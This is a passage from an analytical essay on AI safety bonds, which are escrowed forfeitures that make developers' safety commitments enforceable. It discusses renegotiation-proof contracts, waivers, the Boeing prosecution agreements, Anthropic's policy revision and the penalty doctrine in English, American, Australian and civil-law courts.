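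Under the second term, an inspector in the Hugging Face case could have asked about late May as well as July. If these rights raised the chance that evidence reaches the adjudicator from 0.8 to 0.95, the bond would deter breaches worth up to about $762 million under the ordinary burden of proof. Inspections should start only once a claim has passed the chair's early check, because otherwise the obligee could use a weak claim to look for commercial secrets.

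Sealed review also addresses the developer's most reasonable objection to handing over its logs. A board should see roughly what is in METR's private report, including its 100 or so quotations, and the public might get roughly what is in the redacted version. Under sealed review, though, the board rather than the developer would decide what to redact.

Employees may be the most likely to discover breaches that no outsider suspects. Someone at OpenAI saw the message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If that person had recognized that it mattered, a confidential line to an outside board might have led to an earlier response. SB 53 already protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, but a developer can break a bonded promise without creating such a danger or violating SB 53. A reward could encourage more reports, but it should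 be fairly modest. Even 1% of a $2 billion forfeiture would be $20 million, enough to tempt someone to exaggerate a breach or help cause one.

The penalty for obstruction has to exceed what the developer would lose by cooperating. Suppose the developer's logs would prove a long lapse, for which the schedule sets a forfeiture of $1.7 billion, and there is a 63% chance that neither a waiver nor a court prevents forfeiture. Handing over the logs then costs the developer about $1.07 billion on average. If the forfeiture for destroying them were at most $300 million, the expected loss would be at most $189 million, and the developer would destroy them. A $2 billion forfeiture for destroying the logs raises that expected loss to $1.26 billion, so cooperating costs less, provided the board can tell that the destruction was deliberate.

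An honest developer can lose records in a power failure or a botched software update, and shouldn't forfeit $2 billion for that. But the obligee can rarely prove why another company's files disappeared. It therefore makes sense to reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer must show that the loss was an accident. The developer controls the systems and can prepare by keeping a second copy of the records somewhere else.

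## What stops the parties from waiving forfeiture or rewriting the promise?

Even when the records prove a breach, the developer and the obligee can agree to ignore it. In the running example, the chance of such a waiver is 30%. That chance depends on what each side would gain from a deal, and a developer considering cheating can estimate those gains in advance.

Economists call a contract renegotiation-proof if the parties will never find it in their joint interest to change it later. In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) note that contracts often discourage misconduct by threatening an outcome that is bad for everybody. They ask why parties facing that outcome wouldn't "simply tear up their contract" and agree on something better. A party that expects such a renegotiation from the start has less reason to behave.

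Their simplest example has two people and three outcomes, and it fits a safety bond well if the outcomes are compliance, forfeiture and a cheap waiver. The developer likes the cheap waiver best and forfeiture least. The contract prescribes forfeiture after a breach, but if the obligee also prefers the waiver to forfeiture, the parties will always agree to the waiver instead, so the developer will break its promise on purpose. Renegotiation would do no harm if it never left the developer better off than complying, so the terms of the deal matter as much as whether the parties make one.

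Maskin has argued that perfectly rational people should be able to escape this problem by binding themselves never to reopen a contract, but Moore disagrees. American contract law mostly supports Moore's view. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in a 1919 New York case that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." A bond therefore can't prevent waivers just by forbidding them.

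### What a waiver would cost

Suppose the bond sends forfeited money to a charity, and the board has just found a breach. As before, the developer expects to lose $1.8 billion. The obligee gains nothing by enforcing the bond, so it might waive forfeiture for $200 million. The developer would then gain $300 million from a breach worth $500 million, even if it had been certain to be caught.

Under the redrafted cyber promise, the board catches about 58% of real breaches and wrongly finds a breach in about 8% of cases where the developer complied. If the developer can always buy its way out for $200 million, the bond deters only breaches worth up to about half that sum, or $99 million, to the developer.

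The price depends on who gets the forfeited money and how well each side bargains. The table assumes that the parties always make a deal.

| Situation | Price of a waiver | Largest breach deterred |
|---|---|---|
| A charity gets the money, and the obligee settles for $200 million | $200 million | $99 million |
| A charity gets the money, and the two sides split the $1.8 billion saving equally | $900 million | $447 million |
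| The obligee gets the money, but forfeiture would cost it $1 billion in other ways | $800 million | $397 million |
| The obligee gets the money and has no other stake in the developer | $1.8 billion | $894 million |

In the last row, the parties settle every case, but the bond still deters the breach because a developer that pays $1.8 billion for a waiver is no better off than one that forfeits. Waivers weaken the bond only when they are cheap, and to deter the $500 million breach, a waiver has to cost at least $1.01 billion.

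The third row shows that giving the money to the obligee may not be enough to prevent a waiver. An obligee might run its business on the developer's models, own shares in the developer or need the developer's cooperation on something else. If forfeiture would drive the developer into financial distress, the obligee would share the damage. Once that damage exceeds about $790 million, a developer that bargains hard can get a waiver cheaply enough to make the breach profitable.

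### Contracts that are supposed to impress outsiders

*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) studies a firm that signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor. The contract commits the firm to high output even if the competitor enters the market. Once the competitor enters, though, the firm and its workers would both do better by changing the contract. If the firm and its workers have the same information about the business, the competitor can foresee this change, so the contract does not deter it. A safety bond has a similar weakness because it is meant to reassure the public, which is not a party to the contract.

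The commitment can survive renegotiation if one side has private information. In Dewatripont's model, the firm may keep producing too much because neither side can propose a cut in output that the other has reason to trust. An obligee might likewise refuse to waive a forfeiture if it couldn't tell whether the developer was in financial trouble, since every developer would claim to be. This is a modest argument for letting the board, but not the obligee, see the developer's confidential records.

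The parties may also want to cancel a bond before anyone knows whether the developer will lose it. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) studies the period after someone has done a job but before the results are known. At that point, the threat of a penalty can no longer make the person work harder and only exposes them to bad luck.

Suppose a safety bond requires a developer to forfeit $2 billion to the obligee if anyone steals its model weights. The chance of theft is 2% if the developer spends heavily on security and 20% if it doesn't. Once the obligee is confident that the developer has done the security work, it expects to receive only $40 million on average. The developer would gladly pay $50 million to be rid of the risk, so the two agree to cancel the bond. But a developer that foresees this will skip the security work.

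Fudenberg and Tirole show that the contract can survive only if the obligee has real doubts about what the developer did. If enough developers are careless, the obligee won't offer to cancel for $50 million, because a careless developer would accept and the obligee would give up an expected $400 million. The contract therefore can't guarantee careful work. This problem is worst for bonds that pay out when harm occurs, which may be years after the careless decision. The redrafted cyber promise is less exposed because the developer breaks it on the day it runs a covered model without the safeguards.

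### Boeing's second agreement

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, and on the same day agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its employees had misled regulators about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and promised to run a program to prevent and detect fraud. If Boeing broke the agreement, the department could prosecute it and use its admissions as evidence, so the threat of prosecution in effect served as a bond.

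The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing gave the department "sole discretion" to decide whether Boeing had breached and what to do about it. Boeing would get notice and 30 days to explain itself. The signatories could amend the agreement in writing without asking anyone else, including the families of the people who died in the 737 MAX crashes.

In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce the program it had promised. Boeing thought it had honored the terms, according to Fox Business' *Justice Department says Boeing breached 2021 737 MAX criminal prosecution agreement*. But in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, largely because of how the monitor would be chosen.

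The Justice Department could have gone to trial, but in May 2025 it signed the *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) and agreed to drop the charge. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programs. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would hire a consultant of its own choosing in place of a monitor. The families' money would stay in escrow until a court dismissed the case, so families who wanted a trial were opposing the dismissal that would release their own compensation.

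O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, though he agreed with many of the families' objections. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a post by the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, quotes the order. The judge found that the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" and called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious", given Boeing's signed confession. But he concluded that he couldn't refuse a dismissal merely because he thought it was against the public interest.

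The families lost again on appeal. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that Boeing's breach had released the department from the 2021 agreement, which made the families' challenge to that agreement moot. The court also held that the law on victims' rights did not let it review the merits of the dismissal. Cassell complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called the families' challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

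When the department forgave the breach, it raised Boeing's total criminal fine to the legal maximum and cited improvements in Boeing's program and closer supervision by the aviation regulator. The families had mixed opinions about the deal. A prosecutor could reasonably prefer guaranteed payments to an uncertain trial, even if O'Connor was right that the risk was small. But other companies would have learned that breaching such an agreement can lead to another one, with no conviction and no monitor.

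Enforcement against Boeing required the department to prepare and win a trial, whereas an escrow agent can hand over forfeited cash with one transfer. Apart from that difference, a bond's drafters could easily repeat the same mistakes. They shouldn't let the party that can call the bond decide alone whether to excuse a breach, and they should give the people whom the promise protects, or somebody acting for them, more than a right to be consulted. They should also state that outsiders' rights survive a breach, because that is when outsiders need them.

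### A promise that its maker can amend

A developer doesn't need a waiver if it can change the promise before breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2 had implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and version 3 moved away from such hard commitments. Anthropic didn't need anyone else's permission to make the change, and neither did OpenAI when it began rewriting its own framework a few months later.

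In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gave his personal reasons for leading the change. People generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once Anthropic's models became capable enough. The company's leaders thought the models could reasonably reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defenses in that time without something like a pause, possibly for years, and he didn't think it would help for Anthropic to stop while its rivals carried on.

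He also thought the evidence of danger would stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic had adopted stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that had promised to pause whenever it couldn't rule out a danger might therefore have to pause long before it could persuade others to do the same.

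More generally, Karnofsky argues that rigid promises about a fast-changing field can commit a company to the wrong things. Staff may follow the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable, or neglect dull but important security work that the rule doesn't mention. He does credit the old policy with one partial success, saying that Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without something very like that policy.

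Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise when deciding whether to work for or support Anthropic. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some of its employees had described the commitment to pause as firm. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Some critics agreed that keeping the promise would have been unwise, and credited the company with announcing the change openly. They still thought it should face consequences for breaking the promise, because otherwise nobody would have much reason to believe its next one.

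A bond could have set that price in advance. It probably wouldn't have made Anthropic pause, since a company that expected to lose $10 billion from a pause would rather forfeit $2 billion. But the company would have had to pay to change its mind, and outsiders would have known how much.

Writing a bond on version 2 would have been difficult, though. The drafters would have had to attach a dated copy of the policy, because a promise to follow it "as amended from time to time" would have let Anthropic remove its own obligations by amending the policy. They would also have had to decide whether publishing a weaker policy was a breach. It would make more sense to require forfeiture only when the company did something the old policy prohibited, because the announcement alone endangers nobody and gives people useful warning.

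The escape clause in Version 2 would have caused more trouble. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Somebody would have had to decide whether the rival's safeguards were equivalent, probably without access to its records. The bond could have required Anthropic to get the board's approval before relying on the clause, with a presumption against approval if evidence was missing.

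The safeguards also needed defining. According to Karnofsky, some people believed that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing model weights, while others thought it required less. The next two levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were much less detailed. No one can use a bond to enforce a standard that the developer plans to write later, unless the terms say what applies in the meantime.

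### Making cheap waivers harder

Even an irrevocable letter of credit doesn't make the obligee demand payment. The parties can deal with this by making forfeiture the default. The board would send its finding directly to the escrow agent, who would pay after 60 days unless a valid waiver arrived. Forfeiture would then go ahead even if the obligee did nothing, through fear or neglect.

The parties could also require several organizations to consent to any waiver or amendment. Schelling's buyer used much the same idea when he bet with more people than could be brought together. But requiring everyone's consent also makes it harder to fix a bad promise. In the table, each organization decides independently, with a 30% chance of agreeing to a bad change and a 90% chance of agreeing to a good one.

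| Who must agree | Chance that a bad change passes | Chance that a good change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One obligee | 30% | 90% |
| All of five organizations | 0.2% | 59% |
| Four of five organizations | 3% | 92% |

A four-out-of-five rule seems clearly better than either alternative. If it cut the chance of a waiver after a real breach to 3%, the largest breach that the bond deters would rise from $626 million to about $866 million. If the organizations were just as reluctant to waive a forfeiture after a mistaken finding, an honest developer's expected loss would also rise, from $100 million to about $138 million.

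These figures depend heavily on the organizations being independent. Five organizations that share a funder or depend on the same developer for access might all agree to the same bad waiver. They might also sell their consent. If none of them would receive the forfeited money, $40 million each might be enough to buy it, which brings the total back to $200 million.

Giving the recipient of the money a veto would help. In Baliga and Sjöström (2009), *Contracting with Third Parties*, two people who might otherwise renegotiate a punishment agree in advance to pay fines to a third. A fine only moves money from one person to another, so the three together gain nothing by canceling it. In the charity example, the problem was that the developer and the obligee could make a deal without the charity. A charity with a veto would expect $1.8 billion from enforcement. It might accept somewhat less to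 avoid the risk of losing in court, but any settlement above $1.01 billion would still deter the breach.

Earlier theorists dismissed this solution because the third person could secretly team up with one of the other two. Baliga and Sjöström show that a well-designed contract can prevent such deals, partly by inviting the third person to report them. Their result assumes an incorruptible judge and private proceedings, so that nobody enforcing the secret deal can verify what happened. A published waiver would be easy to verify, so a safety bond can't rely on the same argument. It can still include a similar whistle-blowing clause, which would treat any secret payment for a waiver as a hidden breach and release an organization that reports an offer from liability for having discussed it.

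The law can protect the recipient's veto. Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, the parties generally can't cancel or alter an outsider's right under their contract once the outsider has told the promisor that it assents, unless the contract provides otherwise. American courts usually protect such a right once the outsider has justifiably relied on it, sued to enforce it or agreed to it at a party's request. The charity should therefore sign its assent on the day the developer posts the bond. To limit false claims, the charity shouldn't be able to start a case, since it stands to gain $2 billion from one. It also shouldn't depend on the developer for donations.

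American corporate debt law offers a model for this kind of protection, though a limited one. Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 applies to most bonds that companies sell to the public. It prevents a majority of bondholders from taking away another holder's right to receive payment when it is due, or to sue for it, without that holder's consent. Without this rule, bondholders with close ties to the company could vote to excuse it from paying, at the other bondholders' expense.

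But companies have found ways around the rule. Education Management, a struggling operator of for-profit colleges, arranged to move its assets to a new subsidiary, which would leave any bondholder who refused the deal with a claim against an empty company. In *Marblegate v. Education Management* (2017), a federal appeals court allowed this by two votes to one, because the plan didn't change the legal right to payment. A safety bond avoids this problem if the cash is already in escrow, but the parties could still leave the payment clause alone and change the definition of a covered model so that what the developer did no longer counts as a breach. The recipient's veto should therefore cover the trigger and the evidence rules as well as the payment, and no amendment should apply to anything the developer did before it took effect.

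Public notice would strengthen these protections. The parties could be required to publish a proposed waiver 60 days before it took effect, with their reasons and everything each side would get in return. An obligee might be embarrassed to explain why it was giving up $2 billion of a charity's money for a software discount. Notice alone wouldn't do much to deter an obligee that didn't mind the embarrassment, but it would give the other organizations time to object.

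### Can anyone be trusted to hold the line?

A writer on an online forum argued in 2026 that an AI company probably can't legally bind itself not to race ahead of its rivals. Its board can change its charter, and a nonprofit owner can decide not to enforce the rule. A government might not allow a trigger that destroys valuable models, and lenders can renegotiate a debt. The most promising idea was to give a trusted skeptic most of the company's shares, which would become ordinary shares if the company broke its promise. But the skeptic would then have a financial incentive, worth billions of dollars, to decide that racing was fine.

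The argument is strong against a single guardian whose fortune depends on the developer. It is weaker against a bond that pays cash, since the recipient gains from forfeiture whatever happens to the developer's share price. A default payment also helps, because stopping it would require four of the five organizations to change their minds within 60 days and the recipient to agree. They could still waive forfeiture, particularly if a government pressed them to.

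### When keeping the promise would do harm

The same protections would hold a developer to a promise that had become dangerous. Suppose researchers discover a serious security flaw in a monitoring program that is one of the listed safeguards. The developer would be safer turning the program off, but would forfeit $10 million a day for doing so. Or suppose attackers were breaking into hospitals through flaws that a covered model could find. The developer would also forfeit money if it used the model to help before all the safeguards were ready.

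The parties can foresee the need for changes like these, even if they can't foresee the details. A change that only strengthens the promise should need only the agreement of the developer and the obligee. The developer could replace a safeguard if the outside tester certified in advance that the replacement was at least as strong. Weakening the promise would need the agreement of four of the five organizations and the recipient, and the weaker promise wouldn't apply to a model that the developer was already training.

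Shorter terms would help too. A one-year bond lets a developer reconsider without buying a waiver, and if the developer refused to renew, the public would have warning that it wanted to change course. But a one-year bond on version 2 of Anthropic's policy might have expired before the company's models had the abilities that made the promise hard to keep. A three-year term with a year's notice of non-renewal might be a reasonable compromise, provided the developer couldn't escape forfeiture for a breach by waiting for the bond to end.

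Sixty days' notice is too long in an emergency, so the developer could instead tell the board on the day it departed from the promise. The board would decide afterwards whether the departure had reduced the danger, and the developer would have to prove that it had. The forfeiture would build up as usual, but the escrow agent wouldn't pay it out until the board had ruled. The developer couldn't use the exception for more than 30 days without the five organizations' consent.

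Applying this exception takes judgment, so some cheats would escape forfeiture. Under the four-of-five rule, the bond could still work if a fair number did. If the exception excused one in ten forfeitures, warranted and mistaken alike, the bond would still deter breaches worth up to about $780 million. It would stop deterring the $500 million breach only if the exception excused more than about 42% of forfeitures.

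## Would a court enforce the forfeiture?

Even if nobody waives the forfeiture, the developer can ask a court to undo it. In the running example, the obligee has a 90% chance of winning in court. If that chance fell below about 72%, the redrafted cyber promise would no longer deter the $500 million breach. Under the four-of-five rule for waivers, the promise would still deter the breach if the chance were as low as 52%.

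The main obstacle to enforcement is the penalty doctrine, under which courts refuse to enforce a payment for breach of contract that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. A week of running a covered model without safeguards might cause the obligee no loss, so the developer's lawyers would probably raise this argument first. Courts decide whether a clause is a penalty mostly from its terms when the parties signed, so the answer will usually be the same for every breach. A developer whose lawyers were confident that the clause would fail could ignore the bond from the start.

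### The bonds that started it

A safety bond closely resembles the contract that the penalty doctrine developed to restrain. In sixteenth-century England, a person might promise under seal to pay a fixed sum, with the promise to lapse if he did something else, such as repair a mill. If he did not repair it, the holder of the bond could claim the whole sum without proving any loss.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption trace how courts went on to treat these bonds. The common law courts enforced them as written. The courts of equity, a separate system that could soften strict legal rights, treated the bond only as security and stopped the holder from collecting if the debtor paid the actual loss, interest and costs. An act of 1696 had much the same effect in the common law courts, where the holder could still win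 judgment for the full sum but couldn't collect it once the debtor had paid the assessed loss. By the end of the eighteenth century, judges were requiring holders to prove their losses.

Under those rules, an obligee that had suffered no loss could recover almost nothing on a $2 billion bond. But equity limited its relief against forfeiture in a way that might have helped the obligee. In 1720 Lord Macclesfield refused relief against forfeitures that nobody had meant as compensation, "for there can be none". An obligee could argue the same about a safety promise, since no sum paid to it would compensate the public for a danger already faced.

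### An advertising boss and an £85 parking charge

The modern English test comes from two disputes that the Supreme Court decided together. In one, Talal El Makdessi and a partner sold control of the largest advertising group in the Middle East for up to $147.5 million. If Makdessi then competed with the business, he would lose the last two instalments of his payment, worth up to about $44 million, and have to sell his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill, the value of the firm's reputation and relationships. He did compete, and although the buyer had no recoverable loss of its own, the court upheld both clauses because the buyer had a legitimate interest in his loyalty.

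English courts now treat a clause as a penalty only if the burden it imposes is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) notes that Lord Hodge asked whether the result was "exorbitant or unconscionable". A party may try to deter a breach but has no proper interest in simply punishing one. When well-advised parties of similar bargaining power have negotiated a clause, courts start from a strong presumption that those parties are the best judges of what is legitimate.

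The other dispute is closer to a safety bond. A motorist named Beavis stayed 56 minutes too long in a free two-hour car park, and its operator, ParkingEye, demanded £85. ParkingEye had lost nothing, and charges like this were its only income. The court still enforced the charge because it helped ParkingEye manage the car park in the interests of the shops, their customers and "the public at large". A consumer group argued that only ParkingEye's own interest should count. The court disagreed, but added that this interest would have been enough.

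This case is probably the best authority for treating public safety as a legitimate interest, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the landowner also benefited by earning fees and rent from a well-run car park. An obligee that only buys the developer's software has a weaker claim to be protecting the public than a charity founded to reduce AI risk or a hospital network that a cyberattack might hit. The drafters should choose an obligee like the charity or the hospital network and record its purpose in the contract, because English judges look mainly at the contract and at facts both sides knew.

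The size of the bond also needs a justification. The court accepted £85 partly because local authorities charged similar penalties and a trade association's code set a guideline of £100. A developer would point out that $2 billion is 2,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The obligee could reply that the EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion of revenue would be $1.5 billion. It could also show that deterring a $500 million breach takes a forfeiture of about $1.6 billion. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about loans, in an opinion the UK Supreme Court drew on. She thought an interest rate meant to discourage default was unfair only if it was much higher than necessary for that purpose.

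A flat $2 billion would be harder to defend, because a 1915 House of Lords decision set out a presumption, though only a presumption, against a single sum payable for breaches of very different seriousness. The graded schedule largely avoids this problem. An English court seems more likely than not to enforce a bond with such a schedule and a suitable obligee, though no court has yet ruled on one.

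The English-law analysis of the Windfall Clause was more pessimistic about very large sums. It considered a term in which the parties agree that a windfall is a realistic prospect, so that a developer that broke its promise early might owe billions. It concluded that a court would more likely than not strike out this term as a penalty, because the other party had given nothing comparable in return and would probably have received nothing even if the developer had kept its promise.

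The first of those reasons looks weak, because ParkingEye also received nothing from drivers who left on time. The second is stronger, because a judge may be suspicious of a bond that the developer posts in return for nothing. The obligee should therefore provide something of real value, such as a large contract.

### American courts want a loss

American law is less favorable to enforcement. Section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law, allows parties to fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. It also bars the holder of a bond from enforcing it beyond the loss that the breach caused. Michael Wolf observes that an agreed sum can't be very far from a reasonable estimate of damages.

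The New York Court of Appeals' *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance* (1974) is an uncomfortably close precedent. A property company had finished six apartment buildings and needed certificates from the city before anyone could live in them. To get the certificates, it posted a $100,000 bond and agreed to forfeit $200 for each day that six more buildings were late. They were more than 500 days late, and the city claimed the whole bond.

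The city complained of extra inspections, lost taxes and a continuing breach of its height limits. The court found that the first two losses would probably be small and that the city's most serious disappointments couldn't be measured in money. It concluded that the bond was a penalty. An obligee under an AI safety bond would struggle to argue that a risk to strangers counts as damage if harm to a city's own planning rules doesn't.

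Calling the sum "liquidated damages", the usual term for damages agreed in advance, does little to make it enforceable. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bignall v. Gould* (1886), a private bond for $10,000 used that term, but its holder, who had suffered no loss, recovered only nominal damages.

In California, the burden of proof would fall on the AI developer. Under section 1671 of the state's Civil Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a clause fixing damages in a commercial contract is valid unless the party attacking it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. But in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan Assn* (1998), the California Supreme Court interpreted "unreasonable" much as the Restatement would. A lender had charged a property developer about $113,000 for repaying a $2.3 million loan early, and could do so only because he had been late with an interest payment. The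 court struck out the charge because it bore no reasonable relationship to the harm a late payment might cause, even though the borrower was in business.

The best response is to choose an obligee that could lose a lot. Suppose an insurer covers $40 billion of cyber losses, and a long lapse adds a 4% chance that it will pay out in full. The lapse therefore raises its expected loss by $1.6 billion, which is close to the $1.7 billion the schedule sets for a long lapse. The parties could attach this estimate to the contract. However, the Restatement's commentary suggests that a court shouldn't enforce a substantial sum if the breach clearly caused no loss, and most lapses would probably cause none.

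Drafters therefore need different evidence depending on where the case would be heard. A calculation of how large the bond must be to deter a breach would support it in a London court, but in San Francisco the same calculation would be mostly irrelevant and could even make the sum look like a threat.

### Australia and the civil-law countries

Australia's test is similar to England's. In *Paciocco v Australia and New Zealand Banking Group Limited* (2016), a majority of the High Court of Australia upheld a bank's fees of $35, and later $20, for late credit card payments that cost it about $3. According to Jones Day's *Late Payment Fees Not Penalties* (2016), a clause fails if its purpose is to secure performance and its amount is "out of all proportion" to the legitimate interests of the party it protects. The bank pointed to its own wider costs, such as the capital it had to hold against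 bad debts. The case is therefore good authority for looking beyond immediate losses, but weaker authority than *ParkingEye* for counting the public's interests.

In many civil-law countries, including France, Belgium, Switzerland and Italy, a judge can reduce an excessive sum instead of refusing to enforce it. Germany has a similar rule, but it doesn't apply to commercial contracts. Reducing the forfeiture is less drastic than refusing to enforce it, but a developer can plan for the reduction. If judges routinely cut forfeitures by more than about 20%, the redrafted promise would stop deterring the $500 million breach.

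| Law | When an agreed sum fails | What the obligee then gets | Likely result if the obligee lost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | It is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest | Its provable loss | Enforceable, if the bond is graded and the obligee has a safety purpose |
| Restatement | It is unreasonable given the expected or actual loss | Its provable loss | Unenforceable |
| California | The developer shows that it was unreasonable at signing | Its provable loss | Unenforceable, unless the parties could have expected large losses |
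| Australia | It is out of all proportion to legitimate interests | Compensation for its loss | Uncertain, but better than in America |
| France | It is manifestly excessive | A reduced sum | Enforceable in part |

An obligee and a developer in California could choose English law and have arbitrators in London apply it. A California court might disregard that choice if it thought the result violated a fundamental policy of the state. The court would have fewer chances to interfere if the money was already in escrow in London.

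### Deposits and second chances

A developer that has handed over the $2 billion can still challenge the forfeiture. English law has long let sellers of land keep a 10% deposit if the buyer fails to complete, even if the seller has lost nothing. In *Workers Trust v. Dojap* (1993), a bank selling land in Jamaica had taken a 25% deposit. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from several other countries, held that the bank needed special circumstances to justify more than the customary 10%. It made the bank return the entire deposit, not just the excess over 10%, minus any loss the bank could prove.

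Safety bonds have no customary size, so the first few posted could influence how courts judge later ones, provided that both sides had real bargaining power. Until a customary size emerges, a drafter who sets the amount too high risks a court refusing to enforce any of it.

English courts can also grant relief against forfeiture, which gives someone who has broken a contract a chance to remedy the breach and keep the property at stake. They use this power mostly for tenants and borrowers. It protects property rights but not a right to be paid, so a developer that still owned the money in escrow would have a better argument than one with only a contractual claim to its return. A court would be more willing to grant relief after a late report than after a long lapse, which the developer can't remedy.

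Section 3275 of California's Civil Code lets a court relieve a party from forfeiture if that party fully compensates the other side, unless the breach was grossly negligent, willful or fraudulent. A developer that deliberately ran a covered model couldn't use this section, although it could still challenge the forfeiture clause under section 1671. A developer that broke the promise by an innocent mistake might recover the whole bond if the obligee lost nothing, because full compensation could then be zero.

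This kind of relief can strengthen a bond. Suppose it spared half of the honest developers that would otherwise forfeit, and no guilty ones. The largest breach deterred would rise from $626 million to about $676 million, and an honest developer's expected loss would fall from $100 million to $50 million. Under the penalty doctrine, guilty and honest developers alike escape forfeiture, which weakens deterrence. The parties could write their own exception for innocent mistakes, although guilty developers would try to use it too.

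### Should the doctrine protect a company with $2 billion?

The usual argument for the doctrine is that it prevents oppression. The company in the City of Rye case could hardly refuse the bond, because its finished buildings were useless without the city's certificates. The New York Court of Appeals saw a "potential for grave abuse" if local officials could demand such bonds without any law to limit them. An AI developer that needed a government license to release a model it had spent billions on would find it similarly hard to refuse a bond, however rich it was.

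People also make mistakes about the future. The company in that case apparently fell behind because mortgage lending dried up, which it may not have foreseen when it agreed to the daily charge. An AI developer might promise to install the listed safeguards, believing it always could, then discover that one of them didn't work on its next model. Its executives might also have agreed to the bond because they expected to leave the company before any such problem arose.

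The UK Supreme Court refused to abolish the doctrine, partly because most major legal systems have something like it and because small businesses can need as much protection as consumers. But Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption doubted that judges would have invented it today.

Its critics object that courts don't normally rescue companies from bad bargains. *A theory of efficient penalty* argues that the law here "overtly affronts freedom of contract", and points out that someone who badly needs a promise kept may want a penalty as an extra inducement. In *Ridgley*, Justice Mosk dissented on similar grounds. The lender had wanted to charge for any early repayment, but agreed to drop the charge if the borrower paid on time. Mosk thought the majority's rule would make it harder for borrowers to negotiate such concessions.

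In a 1985 American case, Judge Richard Posner made the argument that best fits safety bonds. He reasoned that a company makes its promise more credible by agreeing to a penalty, because it would be reluctant to agree if it expected to break the promise. He doubted that courts should stop sophisticated companies from agreeing to penalties, but he applied the penalty doctrine because Illinois law required it.

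The critics have the better argument when a developer freely negotiates a bond with a private obligee, because both sides can afford good lawyers and the public benefits if the threat of forfeiture works. Their argument is much weaker when the obligee is a government that can keep the developer out of business.

### Ways around it

Drafters working under English law might avoid the penalty doctrine by permitting an act for a fee instead of forbidding it and setting a payment that may be a penalty. The fee is then a price, and English courts don't review whether prices are fair. For example, the contract could allow the developer to run a covered model without safeguards for $10 million a day.

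Judges look at what a clause does as well as its label, but a daily fee looks fairly similar to a price. ParkingEye's £85 charge didn't, partly because it didn't buy any particular amount of extra time. A $2 billion charge for hiding a breach would be even harder to present as a price. This approach is also less promising elsewhere. In *Ridgley*, the lender called its charge a "conditional waiver" and lost. In Australia, a fee can be a penalty even if nobody has broken a contract, as Australian Contract Law's *Andrews v ANZ Group Ltd* explains.

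Even where this structure works, it has major drawbacks. A developer that paid the fee could truthfully say it had kept all its commitments. The obligee couldn't ask a court to order the developer to stop, because the contract would allow the conduct.

Common-law courts may not enforce a conditional gift, such as a developer's promise to give a charity $2 billion if the developer ever runs an unsafe model, because the charity has given nothing in return. A formal deed solves that problem in England, but a gift that depends on misconduct still looks like a penalty. The developer could instead give the money at the start, and the charity could promise to return it after three years of compliance. English judges have distinguished money that already belongs outright to the recipient from money held as security, and they would probably treat a returnable gift as security. The developer would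 also have to trust the charity not to spend the money.

Staged payments are more promising. The UK Supreme Court held that Makdessi had to earn the last part of his sale price by staying loyal, so withholding it adjusted the price and was not a remedy for breach. A government buying AI services over five years could similarly pay $2 billion of the price in 20 quarterly instalments of $100 million, each due only if an evaluator certified that the developer had kept its safety promise.

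This works only if the money comes from the customer. If the developer were getting its own $2 billion back in stages, a court would probably treat the money as a deposit. The threat also shrinks with each payment, and after four years only $400 million would be left. The customer could hold more back until the end, but the contract shouldn't let it withhold everything it owes over any breach, however small. Senior English judges have accepted that such a clause in a building contract was a penalty.

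A letter of credit gets the money to the obligee before any lawsuit, but it doesn't make a penalty valid. The borrower in *Ridgley* sued after paying the lender and got his money back with interest. A developer could also recover its money unless the contract behind the letter of credit was enforceable.

### A railroad that never came

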